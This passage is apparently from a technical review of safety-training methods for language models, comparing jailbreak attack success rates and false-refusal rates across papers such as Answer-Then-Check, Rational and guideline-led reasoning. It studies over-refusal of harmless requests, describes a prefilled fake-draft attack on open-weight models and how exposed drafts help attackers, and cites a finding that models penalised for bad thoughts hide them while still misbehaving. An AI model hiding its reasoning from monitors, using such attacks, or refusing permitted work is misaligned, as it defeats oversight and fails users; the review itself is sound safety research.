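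### Instructions without training

If the model already has the knowledge, an instruction might be enough. Cao and colleagues tested this with larger commercial and open models. One instruction, called goal priority, told the model to put safety above helpfulness and to write its thoughts first. Another told reasoning models to consider whether the user's input violated a safety policy.

| Model | Attack success, prepared PAIR | Attack success, PAP | Compliance, XSTest | Compliance, OKTest |
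|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 45% | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1, goal priority | 28% | 15% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 47% | 95% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3, goal priority | 16% | 24% | 81% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1, policy instruction | 30% | 18% | 81% | 66% |
| o4-mini, policy instruction | 25% | 14% | 90% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Answer-Then-Check | 10% | 3% | 97% | 89% |

The trained eight-billion-parameter model resisted both attacks better than any of the larger models did with instructions. The instruction also made DeepSeek-V3 refuse many harmless requests. Cao and colleagues conclude that strategies used only when the model runs are not enough, and that models need training to learn the safety policies.

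However, neither prompt asked the model to draft an answer and then judge it. Both fell short, but an untrained model told to follow the Answer-Then-Check steps might do better. The paper used such a prompt during reinforcement learning but does not report how models performed with it before that training.

Other work suggests that models would struggle with the checking step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, gave small reasoning models a set of safety rules, a prompt and an answer, and asked whether the answer was safe. Ordinary safety training made the models produce fewer harmful answers but did not reliably improve their judgement. One became worse at the task, and another stayed close to chance. Zhang and colleagues then trained models on about 6,000 written assessments of their own answers, without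 teaching them to refuse. This made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, which supports training the check directly.

### The harmful draft

One objection to Answer-Then-Check is that it trains a model to write the harmful material it is supposed to withhold. More than 35,000 ReSA targets begin with a summary of an unsafe answer, and training on them makes the model more likely to write such summaries. The attack success rates above cover only the visible reply, not the summary.

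Cao and colleagues scored the drafts separately from the visible replies, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is harmless. For plain harmful requests, the drafts averaged 0.62 and the replies 0.98. Before training, Llama scored 0.99 and Qwen 0.91 on the same requests, mostly by refusing. Training therefore made the models write harmful text, at least in outline, for plain requests they used to refuse. Drafts for jailbreak prompts scored higher, between 0.78 and 0.93.

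Cao and colleagues first reply that a provider can use a simple filter to delete everything before the visible answer, as many services already do to hide their models' reasoning. This works only if the provider runs the model on its own servers. Anyone running released weights controls the filter and can read the draft. They could also stop the model before the check, or write a favourable check and let the model continue from there. Cao and colleagues tested a weaker version of this attack, in which the user's prompt ended with a fake opening and an empty draft. It raised the success rate of the prepared PAIR prompts on Llama from 10% to 22%. They propose rejecting prompts that contain the markers, which would stop the attack only where the provider controls the input.

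Showing the draft creates another risk, even when the model runs on a company's servers. In the tests of attacks that revise their prompts, the scoring model rated each attempt from the visible reply alone. An attacker who could also read the draft and the check would know which disguises had come close to working.

A provider could screen drafts with a guard model before showing them, but guard models are less reliable on text that a model writes before its final answer. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on the prompts, reasoning and final answers of reasoning models, and most did worst on the reasoning. On a measure that combines missed harm and false alarms, Llama Guard 3 scored 63% on reasoning and 66% on final answers. ReSA drafts are much shorter than these reasoning traces, so they may be easier to judge.

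The second reply is to make the draft itself safe through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that meet set criteria. For a harmful request, the reward is

reward = 0.45 × (draft is safe) + 0.45 × (answer is safe) + 0.1 × (format is correct)

where each term in brackets is 1 or 0 and Llama Guard 3 decides the first two. After this training, the drafts scored at least 0.99 under every attack tested, and the average attack success rate fell from about 10% to 1% on Llama and 2% on Qwen. Cao and colleagues conclude that developers could then show the draft to users. The cost appears on WJ-Eval, where Qwen's compliance with harmless prompts fell from 98% to 89%, although it rose on XSTest and OKTest.

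This solution weakens the original argument for the method. The draft was meant to reveal the harm hidden in a disguised request, but a safe draft contains no harm to reveal, so the model must recognise the harm before or while writing the draft. The paper does not test the same reinforcement learning on a model that writes no draft, so the Answer-Then-Check format may contribute little to the better results.

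Rewarding drafts for looking harmless may also make them less informative about what the model will do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives this as the reason for not training directly on the reasoning of two open-weight models. OpenAI had found that models penalised for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. The company left the two models' reasoning unrestricted so that developers could monitor it, but advised them to filter or summarise it before showing it to users.

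## Rational and guideline-led reasoning: two further data recipes

Two methods from early 2025 build on the idea that a model can already recognise most harmful requests. In one, called Rational, a small chat model writes the safety analyses, while in the other GPT-4o writes them, following a list of guidelines on how to reason. Only the guideline method was compared with refusal fine-tuning on the same prompts.

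### Rational: analyses written by a small chat model

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Not Only About Refusal*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write all the training targets. They then used LoRA to fine-tune that same model, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on the results. The writer works under one of two system prompts:

- For a harmful request, the prompt tells it to consider how the request could cause harm, to analyse intent, ethics and likely impact, to watch for malicious aims presented as education, and to refuse clearly.
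- For a harmless request that sounds dangerous, the prompt tells it to explain why the request is harmless, to avoid overcautious refusals, and to justify answering.

Each target consists of this reasoning followed by the refusal or answer. Training leaves out the system prompt and aims to bring P(r | x) close to P(r | S, x), where *S* is the system prompt, *x* is the request, and *r* is the reasoning and response together.

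Choosing between the two system prompts labels a request as harmful or harmless, although Zhang and colleagues present the method as avoiding such fixed labels. The writer is told the verdict and only has to argue for it, whereas the trained model must reach it unaided. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), the model wrote its own reflections without being given a verdict, and these often weakened safety.

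The main text describes no filter for bad rationales. Zhang and colleagues assume that the final response always agrees with the reasoning before it, but this may not always be true of an eight-billion-parameter model's output.

Most of the harmful prompts come from SORRY-Bench, which supplies seven requests from each of 45 categories, each written in 11 styles, for a total of 3,465. Six of the styles change the form of the request, for example through slang or misspellings, and five use persuasion, such as a claim of expert approval. XSTest supplies another 200 harmful prompts and all 250 harmless ones, so only 6% of the training set is harmless.

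Here are the average attack success rates, calculated from the rates for each attack:

| Model and test | Original | Circuit breakers | Rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SORRY-Bench | 9% | 3% | 0.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SORRY-Bench | 32% | 9% | 0.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, HarmBench | 44% | 4% | 1% |

The SORRY-Bench test uses three new requests per category but the same 11 styles as the training data, so low attack success rates are unsurprising. The HarmBench result is stronger evidence because its eight attacks include optimised suffixes and other methods absent from training. PAIR was the most successful of these attacks against Rational, with a 4% success rate.

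Zhang and colleagues also measured the quality of refusals on CoCoNot, a benchmark of requests that a model should decline or qualify. On the benchmark's safety questions, GPT-3.5 judged 26% of the original Mistral model's responses unacceptable, compared with 27% for the circuit-breaker model and 0.5% for the Rational model. When a user described planning a suicide, the circuit-breaker model produced broken sentence fragments. The Rational model declined to give information and urged the user to contact a mental health professional or a crisis line.

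The trained models answered fewer harmless requests than the originals did. Zhang and colleagues tested for false refusals with CoCoNot's harmless requests because XSTest was in the training data. Adding the 250 harmless rationales raised compliance, but not to the original models' level.

### What Rational leaves untested

Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the same prompts with plain refusals. Training on such refusals might produce most of the improvement, as it did in Safety Chain-of-Thought. Circuit breakers use a different kind of training and different data, so testing against them cannot replace this missing comparison.

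The closest substitute is a version of Mistral trained only on about 3,000 harmless Alpaca prompts, each paired with reasoning on why it is fine to answer. The average success rate of attacks that change a request's form fell from 37% to 7%, but persuasion attacks still succeeded 26% of the time. The full method brought both rates below 1%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning alone is enough to handle unusual wording, while resisting persuasion requires harmful training examples. The claim about persuasion is well supported, but the one about wording needs another control, because Llama wrote Mistral's training text and changes of form succeeded against the original Llama only 10% of the time. Mistral may have picked up some of Llama's caution by imitating its writing. Training Mistral on Llama's direct answers to the same Alpaca prompts would have tested this.

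### Guidelines on how to reason

In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (retitled *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* for the conference version), Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) started from base models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. Their pipeline has four steps.

1. Collect harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF and ordinary ones from UltraFeedback, two public datasets.
2. Place the guidelines before a harmful request and have GPT-4o write its reasoning and a final response.
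3. Keep the result only if Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judges that the reasoning follows the guidelines and Llama Guard 3 accepts the final response. Responses to ordinary requests skip this filter.
4. Delete the guidelines and train the base model to produce the reasoning and response from the request alone.

The guidelines have three parts. The first calls for step-by-step reasoning from several angles and allows frank analysis of harmful requests because users will not see it. The second has the writer reflect on its progress and score its safety from 0 to 1. The third has it review those scores before answering. Unlike the rules in OpenAI's deliberative alignment, these guidelines do not define which requests are forbidden. Wang and colleagues adapted the wording from templates that others had posted online. For reasoning models, *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) derives its guideline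 from contrasting cases.

One printed target responds to a question about the best way to shoplift from a jewellery store. The reasoning covers the legal consequences and ethics of theft, and gives a lowest safety score of 0.9. The visible answer says shoplifting is illegal and suggests saving up or buying second-hand jewellery. The score is high because it rates only the text written so far, not the request. If the reasoning drifts into harmful material, the score should drop and the last step should lead to a refusal.

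Wang and colleagues added the parts one at a time, using a small training set of 800 harmful and 2,500 ordinary requests. The table gives attack success rates on the eight-billion-parameter model. Jailbreak Chat is a set of popular hand-written jailbreaks, and Self Cipher tells the model that it is communicating in code.

| Attack | Plain refusals | Reasoning only | With reflection and scores | With the final look back |
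|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Chat | 31.5% | 30% | 11% | 4.5% |
| Self Cipher | 50% | 2.5% | 2% | 0.5% |

Reasoning alone nearly eliminated successful cipher attacks but barely affected the hand-written jailbreaks. The version with scores did not always act on them. In one example, it rated its own text 0.0 and then gave the harmful answer. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because Wang and colleagues describe these runs as LoRA training, but the first and last columns exactly match their results for full fine-tuning.

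### Plain refusals and guided reasoning on the same prompts

For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues used 5,000 harmful and 30,000 ordinary requests. They trained the baseline on the same harmful requests, paired with plain refusals from GPT-4o. Both versions therefore had the same teacher and drew on the same prompts, but the guided targets were much longer and had passed a filter. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they replaced the examples that the filter removed.

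| Attack on Llama-3.1-8B | Test prompts | Plain refusals | Guided reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 200 | 3.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak Chat | 200 | 45.5% | 4% |
| Self Cipher | 200 | 58% | 0% |
| Past tense | 100 | 50% | 17% |
| Persuasion | 50 | 92% | 44% |
| PAIR | 50 | 96% | 68% |

The past-tense attack asks how people used to do something harmful. PAIR gets 60 attempts at each request and needs only one to succeed, which partly explains its high rates. The gap is about six standard errors even for persuasion, which has only 50 prompts. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama showed similar gaps, as did Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B on the two attacks tried on them.

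This advantage over plain refusals is much larger than in Safety Chain-of-Thought, where plain refusals already held attacks on Llama to an average success rate of 4%. Much of the difference is probably because Wang and colleagues trained base models rather than finished chat models, and used only direct requests.

More refusal data of this kind did not reliably help. When the refusal-trained model was trained on the large set instead of the small one, Jailbreak Chat, Self Cipher and persuasion attacks succeeded more often, and only the past-tense attack succeeded less often. Harmful requests also fell from 24% of the data to 14%, which may have contributed. With guided reasoning, no attack succeeded more often after training on the larger set.

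Persuasion attacks remained the weak point, as they did for the Mistral model trained only on harmless rationales. When Wang and colleagues added ten considerations to the guidelines, including the user's intent, the model's role and the law, the attacks' success rate fell from 44% to 30%, a difference of seven prompts that could be chance. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was already trained for chat, the basic method lowered the rate only from 32% to 26%, compared with 4% for a released circuit-breaker model. Rational, which trained directly on persuasive prompts, had almost no such failures.

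An extra instruction at the time of use was more effective against PAIR. Wang and colleagues noticed that most successful attacks used an invented role or scenario, so they told the model to watch for unethical requests even in virtual situations. PAIR's success rate dropped from 68% to 14% against the guided model but stayed at 96% against the refusal-trained model. Wang and colleagues wrote the instruction after studying the attacks, and did not report how it affected harmless requests about fiction.

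On five tests of programming, mathematics and tool use, the guided model averaged 51% and the refusal-trained model 49%. With the small training set, the guided model scored 67% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and the refusal-trained model scored 8%. Writing out steps helps with such problems, so this gain has little to do with safety. On XSTest, the guided model scored 92%, compared with 95% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues give no XSTest score for the refusal-trained model, so we can't tell which kind of training caused more false refusals.

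### Does refusal training leave safety knowledge unused?

Wang and colleagues argue that a refusal-trained model already knows enough to withstand most jailbreaks. Short refusals are easy to learn from surface features of a request, so the model never has to use what it learned in pre-training about crime, weapons or deception. When a jailbreak changes those features, the model fails to refuse even though it still has the relevant knowledge. Training it to reason should make it use this knowledge.

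Their main evidence is a test called best-of-N sampling. Normally they let the model pick the most probable token at each step, which gives one fixed response. For this test they drew *N* random responses to each attack, and counted the attack as a failure if Llama Guard 3 judged at least one of them safe. These are the results for the refusal-trained eight-billion-parameter model:

| Attack | Single fixed response | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
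|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Chat | 45.5% | 20.5% | 5% |
| Self Cipher | 58% | 34% | 16.5% |
| Past tense | 50% | 32% | 20% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 64% | 32% |

The decline shows that safe responses are within the model's range, but the measure can only fall as *N* grows. If each response to a prompt is safe with probability *q*, independently of the others, then

best-of-N attack success = (1 − q)^N

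With q = 0.05, this is 66% for 8 samples and under 4% for 64, even though 95% of the responses are harmful. An attacker who can resend a prompt needs only one harmful response, so the test is also a poor measure of safety in use.

A model without any safety training could pass it too. If every attempt at every plain harmful instruction carried the 68.6% risk that Qi and colleagues measured for the untuned Llama-2-7B, the best-of-8 rate would be 0.686⁸, or about 5%. Wang and colleagues did not run the test on an untuned model. If an untuned model's curve fell as steeply under the same jailbreaks, the best-of-N results would not be evidence of knowledge that refusal training had failed to use.

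Random sampling produces some answers that are garbled, off topic or too vague to be harmful, and Llama Guard 3 could classify all of these as safe. The argument depends on responses in which the model recognises what the user wants and declines, so it would be much weaker if most of the safe samples were just failures to answer.

Some of the results already limit the claim. If all 50 persuasive prompts had the same chance of a safe response, the share with no safe response would fall from 64% with 8 samples to about 3% with 64. The measured share with 64 samples was 32%, or 16 prompts, so sampling did not bring out whatever the model knows about those requests.

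Wang and colleagues also plotted the model's internal activity. In the refusal-trained model, plain harmful requests formed a separate group from ordinary ones, but jailbreaks were mixed in with the ordinary requests. After guided training, almost all the jailbreaks were separate from the ordinary requests. They interpret the earlier mixing as a sign of superficial learning, though it could equally mean that the refusal-trained model doesn't detect the harm in a disguised request. The plot keeps only a few directions of variation. Training a simple classifier on the full internal activity would show whether information about the harm was present but unused.

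The success of guided reasoning is weaker support than it seems, because GPT-4o wrote the reasoning and may have taught the student something new. The conference version tried other teachers, with these average success rates over the four attacks in the table above:

| Teacher | Basic guidelines | Ten added considerations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 32% | 22% |
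| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | 52% | 23% |

The baseline with GPT-4o's plain refusals averaged 61%. With the DeepSeek teacher and the basic guidelines, the student also complied with 18% of undisguised harmful requests, against 3.5% for the baseline. If the training only drew on knowledge the student already had, the choice of teacher should matter less. But teachers also differ in how well they follow guidelines, so the table is not enough to tell whether the training did more than that.

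A fairer test would have the student write its own reasoning. Rational comes close. It trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the model's own analyses, with no stronger model involved, and the model became harder to attack. But Rational's system prompts supplied the verdicts, and the paper included no plain-refusal baseline.

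## Which part of a refusal teaches the model: the statement or the reason

Most of the methods so far add an analysis to the target and keep the refusal statement after it, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of the analysis from the effect of no longer opening with "I'm sorry". Kim and Kim separated the two by training the same models on different parts of ordinary refusals. They found that training on the statement causes many false refusals. Models trained on reasons alone answered far more harmless requests and still declined nearly all plainly harmful ones.

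### Splitting a refusal into parts

The safety examples come from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, where a typical response declines and then explains why. A search for set phrases found this pattern in 1,922 of 2,163 responses. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct put each response into a standard form, with one short refusal statement followed by at least two sentences of rationale. It then produced several variants, changing as little of the wording as possible. Applied to the stop-sign request, with the rationales shortened, they would look like this:

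| Target | Text |
|---|---|
| Statement only | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. |
| Statement, then rationale | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Damaging road signs is illegal, and someone could get hurt. |
| Rationale, then statement | Damaging road signs is illegal, and someone could get hurt. I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. |
| Rationale only | Damaging road signs is illegal, and someone could get hurt. |
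| Generic rationale | This kind of behaviour is illegal, and someone could get hurt. |
| Request-specific rationale | Cutting down a stop sign is illegal, and someone could get hurt. |

Kim and Kim trained four base models on 256 safety examples in one of these forms, mixed with 1,024 general instructions from Alpaca. The prompts, general examples and training settings were the same every time, so only the safety responses differed. Each run used LoRA on a compressed copy of the model and made ten passes over the data.

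### Compliance on harmless requests

The table gives compliance rates in percent on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts.

| Safety targets | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 48 | 56 | 50 | 31 |
| Statement, then rationale | 39 | 49 | 44 | 37 |
| Rationale, then statement | 60 | 60 | 54 | 61 |
| Rationale only | 71 | 75 | 68 | 65 |
| Generic rationale | 66 | 69 | 60 | 60 |
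| Request-specific rationale | 80 | 83 | 72 | 72 |

Removing the statement from the full response raised Llama's compliance from 39% to 71%. That is about 80 more answers, a difference of more than seven standard errors. On OKTest, the other set of harmless prompts, the same change raised compliance by 18 to 22 points in all four models.

Much of the drop in compliance depends on where the statement appears. Moving it from the start of the response to the end raised Llama's compliance from 39% to 60%, about two-thirds of the gain from removing it altogether. Putting it in the middle gave 58%, so the main problem seems to be opening with it. Even with the statement at the end, Llama's compliance was 11 points lower than with no statement.

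This may also explain part of the gain in *Think Before Refusal*, where training with GPT-4's reflections raised the compliance of Llama-3.1-8B on XSTest from 78% to 92%. The baseline opened with the refusal, so moving that statement later may have helped, whatever the reflection contained. The rates are higher than in the table above, probably because safety examples made up 10% of the training data instead of 20% and the scoring was more lenient.

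A rationale placed after the statement did little to prevent false refusals. Compared with the statement alone, it lowered XSTest compliance in three models and raised it by six points in Qwen.

Naming the request in the rationale helped in every model, and compliance was 12 to 14 points higher than with generic rationales. This is probably because "this kind of behaviour is illegal" fits any harmful request, so a model can learn it as another stock phrase. To predict the words "cutting down a stop sign", the model has to use what the prompt asks for.

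These small training runs are better for comparing targets than for producing a finished assistant. Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of the XSTest prompts under the same scoring, more than any Llama model in the table. It complied with 7% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 4% of those in MaliciousInstruct.

### How the judge counts partial answers

The language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored the responses. Its instructions for harmless prompts were to count a response as a refusal if it contained any apology, disclaimer or ethical warning, even if the requested information followed. In one printed example, a model's response begins with an apology for having no physical abilities and then gives tips for shooting a goal in football. Kim and Kim class this as "pseudo-compliance", which counts as a refusal.

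The strictness is justified because automatic judges often disagree with people about such responses. Five graduate students rated 550 responses, and the paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The strict judge scored 0.81, WildGuard, a published classifier, scored 0.60, and the more lenient judge the paper uses for harmful prompts scored 0.48. On XSTest, the students counted 74% of the responses as compliant, the strict judge 71% and the lenient one 81%.

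However, all 550 responses came from the Llama model trained on rationales alone. Models trained on statements are the most likely to apologise before helping, and the strict rule penalises them for it. The students' instructions didn't contain that rule, so the students might have accepted some answers that the judge rejected. The 32-point gap on Llama therefore includes both requests the model declined and requests it answered after an unnecessary apology. Scores from GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, show nearly the same gap, but it had the same instructions as the judge.

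### Harmful requests and jailbreaks

Leaving out the statement made both models slightly less safe on MaliciousInstruct. Llama complied with 2% of the harmful requests when trained on the full response and 6% when trained on the rationale alone. Mistral's rate rose from 0% to 6%. There was no consistent pattern on AdvBench, where Llama complied with 2% in both cases.

The increase may come partly from the scoring. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the rationale-only rate on MaliciousInstruct was 2% for Llama and 0% for Mistral. The original judge made two errors on 120 test responses, so a difference of a few prompts in a hundred is close to its error rate.

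Kim and Kim also tested the models on HarmBench, JailbreakBench, WildJailbreak and SORRY-Bench, which include disguised or adversarial requests. The table shows how often each model complied, averaged over the four tests.

| Model | Statement only | Statement, then rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 21% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 27% | 16% | 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 14% | 13% |
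| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 16% | 15% |

Mistral benefited most from training on reasons, particularly on WildJailbreak, where its rate fell from 33% to 16%. Qwen did not benefit at all. The position of the rationale hardly mattered for Mistral, since a reason written after the refusal gave almost the same protection as a reason alone. Because the model has already refused by the time it writes that reason, the protection must come from what training changed in its parameters. Much of the protection in Reasoning-to-Defend also seemed to come from such changes.

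The jailbreak results cover only part of the threat because the paper describes no attack that keeps revising its prompt against the trained model. Most of the earlier methods did worst against this kind of attack.

General ability was mostly similar after statement-only and rationale-only training, with average scores across six tests of knowledge and reasoning differing by at most about two points. The paper calls the differences negligible, but Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K was 82% with statements and 69% with rationales. Gemma's rose from 58% to 65%, so rationales do not lower GSM8K accuracy in general. The paper does not explain Qwen's drop.

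### Declining without a refusal statement

A rationale-only response is the answer the user sees. When asked how to blow up a house, the trained Llama model replied that this is "highly illegal and dangerous", warned of deaths and suggested professional help for problems with a home, but it never said it was declining. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it went straight to the instructions.

Unlike the other methods, this one has no separate analysis stage. The model chooses between a warning and an answer from the prompt alone, as in refusal fine-tuning, but it makes fewer false refusals. Better judgement about harmless requests therefore does not always require a written analysis. The model also generates no extra tokens on ordinary questions.

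A program that searches for phrases such as "I cannot" would miss a refusal that has no refusal statement, and a user might wonder whether the assistant had understood the question. Such a refusal would also be unusual among current models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 90% of refusals were explicit and only 3% on average put an explanation first.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found in an experiment that people viewed refusals less negatively when they came with an explanation. This supports explaining a refusal, but it doesn't show that people would prefer an explanation without a stated refusal.

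### Response length and prompting

Rationales are longer than refusal statements, averaging 361 characters against 89, so their length might explain the benefit. To test this, Kim and Kim kept only the first sentence of each rationale, which reduced the average to 98 characters. Llama's compliance on XSTest was 74% with the shortened rationales, compared with 71% with the full rationales and 48% with the statements alone. The other three models also stayed within five points of their full-rationale results. The longest targets, which combined a statement with a rationale, were among the worst for false refusals.

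Prompting the trained models to reason raised compliance far less than changing the training data did. Adding "Let's think step by step" before each test prompt raised compliance from 39% to 41% for the Llama model trained on full refusals and from 71% to 72% for the one trained on rationales.

That is a weak test of reasoning, though. These were base models with only 1,280 training examples, and the paper does not report whether they wrote any steps in response to the cue. In the pilot for *Think Before Refusal*, asking for an explanation did reduce false refusals, but those were finished chat models with far more practice at following instructions.

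Examples in the prompt had a much larger effect. Kim and Kim gave base models a few example conversations, including three harmful requests with responses. Llama answered 52% of XSTest's harmless prompts when those responses contained both the refusal statement and the rationale, and 81% when they contained only the rationale. A few examples can therefore make a model refuse harmless requests without any change to its parameters.

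### Fixed openings

The statement might do harm because it expresses refusal or because it is always the same. Kim and Kim tested the second possibility by putting "Thank you for asking!" before each rationale. The phrase mentions neither danger nor refusal, but Llama's XSTest compliance dropped from 71% to 44%, close to the 39% with an ordinary refusal statement. Compliance fell by 11 to 20 points in the other models.

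When a user asked how to fix a crack in a pipe, for example, the model thanked them, warned that working with pipes can be dangerous and recommended a plumber. The description of the data implies that only the safety examples received the phrase. If so, a warning followed the phrase in every training example that contained it, so once the model had written the phrase, a warning was the likely continuation.

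An earlier method used this kind of association deliberately. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) placed one special marker before every refusal in the training data and another before every ordinary answer. After training, a response that began with the refusal marker was very likely to be a refusal. A developer could then adjust how cautious the model was by setting how probable the refusal marker had to be before the model used it.

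Varying the wording of the statement helped less than removing it. With 15 hand-written versions in different tones, compliance rose from 39% to 55% on Llama and from 49% to 63% on Mistral, but stayed at 44% on Gemma. Mistral also became less safe, complying with 10% of AdvBench's harmful requests, compared with 1% when the wording stayed the same.

Safety data is often repetitive. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of two-word sequences in training data and found a score of 0.048 for safety data and 0.205 for general instructions. They too link repeated refusal templates to false refusals.

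### Attaching the statement to one keyword

The most direct test of the link between words and refusals used 256 harmful prompts, each containing one of five words: drug, kill, money, steal or shoot. In each version of the training data, the responses to the about 51 prompts containing one chosen word began with a refusal statement, and the rest gave only a rationale. The table shows how often the resulting Llama models answered 50 harmless prompts containing each word.

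| Word that received the statement | Drug | Kill | Money | Steal | Shoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 82% | 60% | 64% | 88% |
| Drug | **70%** | 86% | 42% | 70% | 88% |
| Kill | 80% | **76%** | 42% | 64% | 88% |
| Money | 86% | 80% | **36%** | 64% | 88% |
| Steal | 86% | 84% | 42% | **52%** | 90% |
| Shoot | 80% | 80% | 42% | 64% | **72%** |

Compliance was lowest for each word when that word had received the statement. For "money", though, compliance fell from 60% to 42% no matter which other word had received the statement, so only the further six-point drop (three prompts) is specific to "money".

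It is fairer to compare each bold figure with the average of the other four statement versions in its column. By that measure, the chosen word lowered compliance in all 20 cases across the four models, by about 11 points on average. With 50 prompts per word, a single case could be due to chance, but the same result in all 20 is strong evidence that the statement ties refusal to individual words. Röttger and colleagues had suspected such a link from the XSTest results.

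Harmless wording, as well as alarming words, may cue a model to refuse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the openly harmful words from harmful training prompts and treated the remaining wording as possible triggers. In the models' internal activity, harmless requests that the models refused were closer to these triggers than those they answered. A model can therefore learn to refuse a request because it contains innocent phrasing that was common in the model's safety data.

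### How certain the model is of its first token

Kim and Kim also measured how settled each model was on its first token, using entropy:

H₁ = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

Here *p(v)* is the probability that the response begins with token *v*. The entropy is zero if one token is certain. With natural logarithms, exp(H₁) gives the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty. These are the averages for Llama:

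| Prompts | Statement, then rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (AdvBench) | 0.04, or about 1.0 tokens | 1.11, or about 3.0 tokens |
| Harmless but alarming (XSTest) | 0.25, or about 1.3 tokens | 0.84, or about 2.3 tokens |
| Ordinary (AlpacaEval) | 0.62, or about 1.9 tokens | 0.76, or about 2.1 tokens |

The first row is unsurprising, since one of the models was trained to begin nearly every response to a harmful request in the same way. The second row is more informative because it covers prompts that sound alarming but are harmless. The statement-trained model's openings were almost as predictable on these prompts, and it refused most of them. Low entropy alone does not show a fault, because a helpful opening can be just as predictable.

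Kim and Kim blanked out one token of the prompt at a time and measured the change in entropy to find out which words mattered. They then judged by hand what kind of word each model relied on for 79 XSTest prompts. The rationale-only model relied on meaningful words in 78 of the 79 cases. The model trained on both statements and rationales relied on meaningful words in 7, risky words in 48 and meaningless words in 24. These counts depend partly on the researchers' judgement of which words are meaningful.

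### Larger safety sets

Bianchi and colleagues found that too many safety examples make a model refuse harmless requests. The effect depends heavily on what the examples contain. This table shows Llama's compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts as the number of safety examples grows.

| Safety examples | Statement only | Statement, then rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
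| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 35% | 70% |

Training on eight times as much data cut compliance by two-thirds when the data contained only statements, but hardly changed it when the data contained only rationales. Qwen was less stable. Its compliance fell from 65% to 54% with rationales, but it still did much better than with statements, where compliance fell from 31% to 20%.

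At 512 examples, Mistral complied with 12% of MaliciousInstruct's requests after rationale-only training and Gemma with 11%, compared with 3% and 6% after training on the full response. At 2,048 examples, the rationale-only rates were between 0% and 4% for all four models. A developer using a few hundred rationales would need to check how often their particular model complies with harmful requests.

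### Fixed templates in the other methods

For someone writing safety data, the practical advice is to give a short reason that names the request and to avoid opening with a fixed formula. The last part seems to count against methods that start every target with a template. Whether it does depends on which examples carry the template. By Bayes' rule, an opening changes the odds that a training example is harmful as follows:

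P(harmful | opening) / P(harmless | opening) = [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] × [P(opening | harmful) / P(opening | harmless)]

If only harmful examples have the opening, the denominator of the last fraction is zero and the opening marks an example as harmful. If every example has the opening, the fraction is 1 and the opening gives no information about harm.

Yang and colleagues' Safety Chain-of-Thought (SCoT) begins every target with the template "I need to verify the dangerousness of the user's request to", followed by the summary, so the opening also names the request. By this reasoning it should do much less harm than "I'm sorry", but this prediction remains unchecked without a false-refusal test of the SCoT models.

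In Answer-Then-Check, Cao and colleagues also open harmful and harmless examples with the same markers. Their models refused few of XSTest's harmless prompts, so a fixed opening need not cause many false refusals, although the harmless jailbreak-style prompts in the training data could alone explain that result. In Reasoning-to-Defend, Zhu and colleagues also put reasoning before both kinds of answer. The visible refusal can still begin with "I'm sorry", but by then the model has written its reasoning.

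Think-Before-Refusal is the exception, because only its harmful examples have reflections. The self-written reflections open with a fixed phrase, "This query asks for", which probably came to signal a harmful prompt. GPT-4's worked example had no such opening, which could be another reason GPT-4's reflections worked better.

Repeating the neutral-opening experiment with "Thank you for asking!" before the 1,024 general answers as well would test this account. If Llama's compliance returned to about 71%, the harm would come from using the phrase only in safety examples. If it stayed near 44%, fixed openings would be a problem even when every example shares them, and the templates in Safety Chain-of-Thought and Answer-Then-Check would need to be re-examined.

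## Training methods that write no analysis, and failures of the analysis itself

A model can gain from safety training without writing an analysis, as Kim and Kim's rationale-only models did. Three other methods harden a model through training alone, so it writes nothing extra when it answers.

### Decoupled refusal training

This method dates from 2024, before most of the work on training chat models to write analyses. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan et al., 2024) started from the observation that chat models rarely refuse after their first few words. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to 800 attack prompts, a refusal word appeared among the first five tokens 478 times and later only twice.

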